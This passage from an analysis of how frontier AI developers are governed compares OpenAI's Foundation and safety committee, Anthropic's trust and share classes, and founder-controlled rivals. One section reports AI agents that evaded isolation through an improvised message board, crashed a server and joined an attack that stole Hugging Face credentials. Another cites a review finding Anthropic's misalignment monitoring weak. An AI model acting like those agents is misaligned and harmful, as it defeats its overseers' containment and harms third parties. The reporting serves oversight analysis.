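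OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The concern is reasonable, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its work, and the 2023 board had badly misjudged the staff. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required directors with seats on both boards to take annual training on their duties. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, so it seems unlikely to make the directors much more independent.

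The attorneys general also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY, but each joined both boards. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing.

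Paul Christiano became the second separate director on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee and will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

This clearly satisfies Delaware, which asked for at least two directors outside the company's board. Under California's slightly different wording, at least one "current" director besides Kolter will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing members should have left the company's board, which fits OpenAI's own statement that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation. But Bonta could also read the word to mean anyone who is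 a director when the year ends. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company's conduct, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

It is harder to say whether the company has the independent majority that the agreement demands. Altman is the only employee on the board. But the company's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests matter, and several directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. Obsolete named Taylor, D'Angelo and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi in 2025, and Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant customers. If none of these five counted as independent, only three of the company's nine directors would. (Bret Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce, chairs both boards.)

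### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The committee began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four leaders. He was still a member when OpenAI appointed Kolter that summer. In September, OpenAI made the group an oversight committee, with Kolter as chair and Altman no longer a member.

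The best evidence that the committee has used its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's case in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Its requests for information or more data before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and he said the company had not resisted.

This is more than most critics of the structure would have predicted. But Kolter did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and there is no public record of the committee cancelling a release. If OpenAI never objected, it may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that the company could easily accept. There is also no public record of the committee refusing a launch that Altman wanted, which would be a harder test of its authority.

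Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, which limits what can fairly be inferred from his reply, but he did not mention that the board he chairs has a committee that is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

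The testimony happened to coincide with the start of OpenAI's worst known safety failure, which Not For Private Gain (2026) describes in a review of OpenAI's first ten months under the agreement. From May 12, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board. Staff noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

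The committee's best-known power would not have helped here, because OpenAI had not released the models. But the committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded better containment or monitoring if it had known about the earlier warnings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, and OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in the agreement. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because there was no sign of a breach. It called three potentially noncompliant:

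- **Safety decisions based only on the mission.** The rule is in the company's charter, but the campaign thinks the Hugging Face attack raises doubts about whether the company follows it.
- **Staff and resources for the nonprofit.** The campaign found no evidence that anyone works full time on overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive.
- **A majority of independent directors.** The campaign has the same concern about business ties.

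The evidence for the first criticism is fairly weak. Directors who cared only about the mission could still have failed to prevent an accident, especially if nobody told them about the warnings. The second seems more serious, because the committee is a few part-time directors with other jobs, who cannot easily check what thousands of employees and many more AI agents are doing. OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the committee's budget and a list of the times it has intervened, as the campaign has asked.

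The review also criticises the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, so it does not reflect the committee's power to demand more than the thresholds require. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new policy, but according to the campaign, that policy omits the promise to stop development when a model reaches critical capabilities. The committee is therefore one of the few bodies that could hold OpenAI to that promise.

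GPT-6 Astra soon tested that promise. OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards its policy calls for at the critical level when it concluded that the model's hacking abilities had reached that level. It paused some training and testing in August, restarted its largest training run on August 28, and released Astra in early September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on releases like this one. The committee therefore evidently did not stop Astra. The article adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

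The Foundation appointed Christiano within days of the release, which filled one of the gaps in the campaign's review. He would be an unusual choice for a board that only wanted to approve launches. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify. He has only one vote on the committee, but his resignation in protest would embarrass OpenAI, which may give him additional influence.

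Besides relying on the committee, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he called entirely foreseeable in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The lawsuit contradicts the idea that he would lose interest after the restructuring. But he brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a developer that had never been a charity. The lawsuit is therefore better evidence for ordinary regulation than for the special conditions of 2025.

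### The next round of money

OpenAI still needs outside capital, which has recently become harder to raise. In September 2026 it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

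OpenAI has also been preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), and in November Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes puts the listing in the first half of that year.

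A listing would not automatically weaken the Foundation. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's contract will both survive the listing. The attorneys general will have 21 days' notice of any change to the Foundation's share rights, but the memorandum provides only for "advance notice" of changes to the committee's authority. If investors demand changes to either, the Foundation's board would decide whether to agree. The company needs the investors' money, and nine of the board's eleven directors also help to run the company.

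## Anthropic: a trust, founder votes and a public listing

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI is still preparing for its own listing. The terms give outside investors almost no say in who runs Anthropic. A trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders control the vote for the other three. No trustee helps to run the company, so the trustees are more independent than their counterparts at OpenAI, but no attorney general oversees them.

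### Three years to fill four seats

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Its five trustees were to gain the right to elect a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. Two of the first trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, knew AI risk well, and both left within a year. Matheny ran the research institute RAND, and Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

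*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one left from the original five. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing Bernanke's appointment.

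Shortly before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston wrote that the trust seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption but less so about losing control of AI. He noted in its favour that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Trustees don't need to be engineers to choose good directors, but they may one day have to decide whether a director has ignored a technical warning. It would help if at least one of them had worked on how to keep AI under control.

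*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says that a new trustee needs a majority vote of the existing ones. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit, and must tell the board's nominating committee about an appointment in advance. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so she will hear about each candidate beforehand but can't veto one. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on the committee, but Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to include her, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

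The trust was slow to fill its board seats. Its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024, and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined on February 13, 2026. On April 14, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority of the board.

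That was well ahead of the 2027 deadline, but the majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on May 22, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that his seat was still empty on October 7, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that divided the trust's directors from the rest, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

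The April majority may not have been fully independent. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell. loops infers that the trust did, because the other seats were accounted for. Kingston first thought so too, but later decided that Anthropic had more likely counted Daniela Amodei as the trust's fourth director. If he is right, the majority depended on the chief executive's sister, who also helps run the company.

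### The shareholder override

Most criticism of the trust has concerned the override by a large majority of shareholders, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Critics imagined an investor buying enough shares to reach the threshold, replacing the managers with people who cared only about profit, and selling once the share price rose. Amazon's and Google's large stakes made this look easier.

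The exact threshold was hard to establish. According to the website Longterm Wiki, there were two routes until November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, and the other required majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred shares. The 75% excluded non-voting preferred shares and the trust's own stock.

Anthropic replied that the trust's designers might have made mistakes. Morley and colleagues explained that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake. These are reasonable arguments for having some override, but poor ones for keeping its terms secret, as Anthropic did for three years. The worry about Amazon and Google has a better answer, which is that their non-voting shares could not count towards the 75%.

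By September 2026 the company's charter contained no override. In it, loops found only a way to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, which needed the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any override without the trust's consent therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement four days later among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

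### The listing and its five classes of shares

On November 18, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks running the sale had exercised their option to buy another 147 million. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic keeps about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

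Google and AMD had already promised some of this money. Google had promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions, and its $10 billion purchase counts towards that sum. AMD's $2.5 billion is half of what it had promised earlier. But Anthropic now has the cash and no longer has to meet the conditions for it.

The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with details from Lichtenberg and Rijo. The "general vote" is the ordinary shareholder vote on resolutions and on the directors the trust does not choose.

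| Class | Votes | Share of profits | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | The public, founders and other shareholders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders; anyone who joins a rival loses the shares |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) |
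| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund |
| T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) |

After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. Neither has any votes, though with one vote per share they would together have had more than a quarter. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A, but the buyer gets only part of the 49.9%.

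According to the prospectus, public investors holding Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's structure is unusual in that its founders can't elect most of the board.

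The founders' voting power hardly depends on their wealth, which is also unusual. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke. A founder who has given away most of their shares has less to gain from a rushed launch, although the remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion.

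The listing moved one board seat from the investors to the founders. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders elected one, and the trust elected four. Now shareholders elect three in the general vote. By September, investors had already lost the special approval power that the charter's 61% rule had apparently given their director, though loops thinks a separate agreement probably still gave that director some powers. Anthropic raised more money than in any earlier round and gave its new shareholders less power than its old ones had, which seems inconsistent with the view that each funding round weakens a company's protection from investors.

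### Who decides

The trust fills four of the seven board seats, although Zinner notes that one of the four needs an additional approval. If someone outside the trust controls that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, which is less than a majority.

The founders normally decide the other three seats. A majority of them must agree on how to use the Class F votes, which takes four people while all seven remain, so the two Amodeis can't do it alone. Once one founder has left, a three-to-three split is possible. If there is no majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. For example, a candidate backed by 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes and win.

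The Class F share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors. According to KSL, the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would be up for election each year. If the shareholders' three directors were spread across all three groups, a hostile investor would need three annual elections to replace them. The trust would still elect the majority of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

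Delaware law normally requires a company's board to approve a merger and then a majority of the voting power to accept it. The trust's directors can block a sale of Anthropic at the board stage if all four of their seats are filled and they agree with each other, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before a majority of its shares changed hands. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would still have only 49.9% of the general vote, which rules out the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales had in mind.

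A decision to delay a model would rarely come to a shareholder vote. Executives decide when to train and release models, and the board can overrule them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trustees can advise the company and replace their directors, but Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the registration statement gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz wrote that the trust could block important decisions, but it can do so only if its directors are willing to vote that way.

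Under the earlier charter, the trust also had a right to be notified before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would help against a secret sale of the technology, but not if a trustee thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model to its own customers.

Shareholders have almost no say in a delay, but suppliers could make one expensive. Rijo found that Google can tie some of its promised funding to Anthropic's revenue, though the targets are blacked out in the published contract. A long enough delay might make Anthropic miss a target and lose that funding. Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent with loans at 9% interest, rising to 13% for loans made during a breach of the agreement. For now the suppliers have only modest leverage, because Google has $10 billion left to provide and Anthropic has just raised more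 than ten times that.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The remaining case is removing the trust's powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

The share classes fit this reading. The founders can deliver a majority of the general vote on their own. The employees' class votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use this class to break ties on some corporate issues. If the employees' class votes on changes to the trust's powers, the founders need the employees' support to remove those powers.

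The required majority also matters. If the old 75% threshold applied to the general vote, the founders would need 24.9 percentage points beyond their Class F votes, or about half of all Class A votes. Their own ordinary shares are probably around a seventh of Class A, so they would need the rest from outside investors and employees who own ordinary shares. Mowshowitz's reading therefore works best if a simple majority is enough or employees own a great deal of Class A.

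Under either threshold, outside investors can no longer use the override alone. Together they have less than half of the general vote, so any override that counts Class F needs the founders' support. Fried and Reiter praised the override because it lets investors dismiss guardians who go too far. After the listing, the executives are best placed to dismiss the guardians who are supposed to check them.

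The employees' vote is then the trust's main defence, and a real one, because the founders would have to persuade thousands of people, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission. But these people work for the founders and own shares that a long delay might make less valuable. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Employees who resign in protest and join a rival also lose their vote, which removes some of the people most likely to dissent.

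Mowshowitz's claim needs qualifying because founders and employees can't vote down an individual board decision. If the trust's directors refused to release a model, the founders would have to take away the trust's power and then replace the directors. That would take time and might fail, and Anthropic would have to explain it publicly. The trust can therefore probably delay a decision even if it would lose a prolonged fight. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust lost its share.

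### The record on safety decisions

All of this concerns what the trust could do. There is much less evidence of what it has done.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company thinks a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. The policy contained the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026 for cases where a competitor has a comparable model. Under the earlier version, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could comment but had no veto. The trustees' appointees held at most half of the board seats at the time of the February change.

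Nobody has published what the trustees advised. They may have agreed with the change, since a promise to stop while less careful rivals carry on does not obviously make the world safer. But the promise was Anthropic's best-known safety commitment, and no trustee is known to have objected when the company weakened it, although the trust is meant to protect the company's mission.

Management has also made decisions that cost money. In the same month, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed its limits on military uses of Claude, and the company refused. No one has described the trust as playing a part in that decision either. The pressure came from a government, and no share structure can prevent that.

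In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. A company interested only in quick sales would probably have released it more widely, so the decision is good evidence that Anthropic will limit a launch. It is weak evidence that Anthropic will do so against its investors' wishes, because its largest backers had little reason to complain. The first organisations to get access included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which have invested in Anthropic, and the restriction also made the model harder for rivals to copy.

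To check the company's own account of its safety, the trust receives regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and approves the choice of reviewers. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

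METR was harsher about the evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. This matters for the trust because its directors rely on much the same people and reports. If METR is right, a board could do its job conscientiously and still approve a dangerous model. Limited capabilities also stop being a reassurance as the models improve.

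Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a two-page commentary by the trustees, after the company's assessment of itself. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year. The commentary would be most useful if the trustees listed what they had asked the company to do and whether it had agreed.

The November delay is the strongest example of restraint so far. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Smaller research projects continue.

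Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The delay went further. It also came only eleven days after trading began, when Anthropic already had the investors' money and they lacked the votes to reverse the decision. A chief executive who could lose his job over a bad quarter would have found the delay harder to announce. The structure may therefore already have helped by protecting the founders, though the trustees are not known to have played a part.

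The direct effect on safety was probably small, because a short gap in one company's pretraining does not stop its other research or its rivals. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate covers only the delay. Anthropic could gain more from six weeks of work on security, or from persuading other developers to do the same, but neither benefit is certain.

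We also learn little about the trust from the delay, which the chief executive himself wanted. Neither the trustees nor their directors are known to have blocked anything management wanted, or to have refused a launch that investors demanded. The trustees have not publicly removed a director, and no one is known to have tried to remove the trust. A harder case could come in January, if the security work is unfinished and Amodei wants to start training anyway. The trust's directors could then stop him only by voting together, and they would need all four seats filled to be sure of winning.

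## Developers controlled by a parent company, a founder or a few backers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a separate body meant to protect their mission. The others answer to a parent company, a founder with most of the votes, or a few backers. Such owners can often ignore outside investors, which removes one source of pressure on safety decisions. But nobody at these companies has the job of objecting if the owners want to take a risk.

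### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders reportedly required Google to create an ethics and safety board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once.

DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to negotiate more independence from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power, since it lost £477 million in 2019 and Google covered its losses. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind.

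OpenAI's nonprofit kept some of its power because two attorneys general could go to court over it. DeepMind reportedly had a private agreement with Google that only the two companies could enforce, and Google owned DeepMind after the sale. The condition on military use doesn't seem to have lasted either. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

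According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an internal group called the Launch Review forum now approves each new model. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks and opportunities but does not approve launches.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. If a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, such as helping with a cyberattack, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. In making that judgment, the company may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, another release probably adds little risk. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them,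 even though the reasoning makes sense for each company on its own.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves such judgements to "the appropriate governance function". The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades developers on safety, found it unclear which body at the company could stop a release independently of the executives. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

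A rich parent company can spare an AI developer from negotiating with new investors every year. Google, for example, can pay for its AI division's research out of profits. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, also held just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025, which limits the power of other shareholders.

But Google still felt pressure from competitors, and it changed course without investors having to force it to. It held back its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 and 2022, partly because it worried about errors and its reputation. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public.

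### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore elect every director. Most outside shareholders have repeatedly supported a proposal to give each share one vote, and he has voted it down each time.

In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value while Zuckerberg spent billions of dollars on virtual reality. Most chief executives would have risked losing their jobs, but Zuckerberg kept his and continued the project. He did lay off 11,000 employees that November. Founder control evidently protected him from investors but did not make him indifferent to the share price, which also affects employees' pay.

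Zuckerberg has had the same freedom with AI. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI work, and reorganised that work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that publishing models' parameters made AI safer. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. He may have been right both times, and he could change his position without any shareholder's consent.

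Meta's Chief AI Officer approves model releases under a framework from April 2026. The board oversees general compliance, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the framework doesn't specify the board's power over releases. Meta is developing a way for employees to report breaches, anonymously if they wish. The reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the director of alignment and risk, who run the safety process, and to others. An employee who thinks these two approved a dangerous model may therefore hesitate to report it.

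Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, could also discourage people from speaking up. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting her critical memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI took on a legal commitment to the public in April 2023, when it became a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI quietly ended that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it a year later in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose. Benefit status offers little protection if the person who controls a company can drop it without anyone noticing.

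SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, and SpaceX's shares began trading in June. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He owned 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten (InvestingLive, 2026). These figures imply that the other Class A holders together had about 9% of the votes.

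Musk would keep control even if his share of the total vote fell below half, because Class B holders elect a majority of the directors however the other shareholders vote, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that only a Class B vote can remove him as chief executive or chair. Fund overseers pointed out in a protest letter that he could lose his job only by voting for his own removal.

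Anthropic and SpaceX each have a special class of shares that elects most of the board. A trust holds Anthropic's class, while SpaceX's founder holds almost all of that company's class. Such shares can therefore limit a founder's power or make it nearly absolute, depending on who holds them.

It is less clear who makes safety decisions at SpaceXAI. xAI's August 2025 risk policy did not name anyone who approves releases or any body that oversees them. It allowed the company to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks found in testing. The Future of Life Institute still used that policy in its June 2026 assessment. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chair, so he presumably makes the final decision.

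Full control by a founder worried about AI's dangers was not enough to make xAI one of the safest developers. Musk has warned about those dangers for more than a decade, and in 2024 he supported a Californian safety bill that most of the industry opposed. Yet xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. xAI tightened Grok's limits in January 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. No pressure from inside the company is known.

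### DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capital firms wanted products and a way to sell their stakes, which didn't suit a company that put research first. High-Flyer's clients had no say in DeepSeek because they had invested only in High-Flyer's funds. Company records from early 2025 showed that Liang held about 84% of DeepSeek. The outside investors who joined in a 2026 funding round have a reason to want profits, but Liang's large contribution to that round limited how much of the company they could buy.

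DeepSeek used its freedom to do research and publish models. It has not published a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, although it has signed Chinese industry commitments that include naming someone responsible for safety at each company.

The Chinese state probably has more power over DeepSeek than any investor. Companies in China must register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering AI services to the public. Those that break the various laws can be fined up to 50 million yuan ($7 million) or 5% of turnover, or have a service suspended. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly covers the most severe risks from frontier models. DeepSeek could therefore follow the rules and still do little about those risks.

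Safe Superintelligence makes the strongest claim to independence from investors. When Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company, they wrote that their business model left safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company has no product, so it has no customers or launch dates.

Safe Superintelligence has not published its investors' terms. Venture investors usually get rights such as board seats and vetoes, which seldom let them order a launch or demand their money back. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and Sutskever turned it down, so his investors either could not force a sale or did not want one.

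Investors' influence will grow when the company needs more money. Sutskever said in November 2025 that it might not go straight to superintelligence as planned, both because the work could take a long time and because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. There is no sign that investors asked for the change. Still, the company's insulation from their influence depends on its cash, which a few years of delays could use up.

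Outsiders also know little about Safe Superintelligence. California's main AI safety law requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million, so a company that sells nothing is exempt however capable its models are. SpaceX had to disclose Musk's voting power before it could sell shares to the public, but Safe Superintelligence has had no similar reason to disclose anything. Having few owners seems to reduce pressure from investors, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to check what a developer does with that freedom.

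### How the AI Safety Index compares developers

The latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

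The governance grade covers company structure and three aspects of whistleblowing. The table also includes the institute's own rating of each whistleblowing policy, which the experts saw before grading.

| Developer | Who controls it | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | B | 5.7 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | C | 5.4 | 2.28 |
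| Google DeepMind | Google | C- | 5.6 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D+ | 4.7 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Founders and stock-market investors | F | 0.0 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | D- | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | F | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Liang | F | 0.0 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Founders and private investors | F | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The two developers with special guardians rank first and second. There is only a 1 in 36 chance of this in a random ranking, so it is probably not a coincidence, but the guardians may not be the cause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, then created the trust and wrote detailed safety policies. They might have run a fairly careful company under any structure.

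The scores of developers without guardians also vary widely. Google DeepMind scores 1.36 points more than xAI but only 0.27 less than OpenAI. Size doesn't explain the scores well either. DeepSeek and Mistral are fairly small and come last, but Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, scores almost the same as Z.ai.

The governance grades are weak evidence about company structure. Three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the experts had little evidence on structure. For Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, that evidence consisted of the words "For-profit company". It omitted Zuckerberg's votes and Liang's ownership, so an expert relying on it could not have told a company with one powerful founder from one with thousands of equal shareholders.

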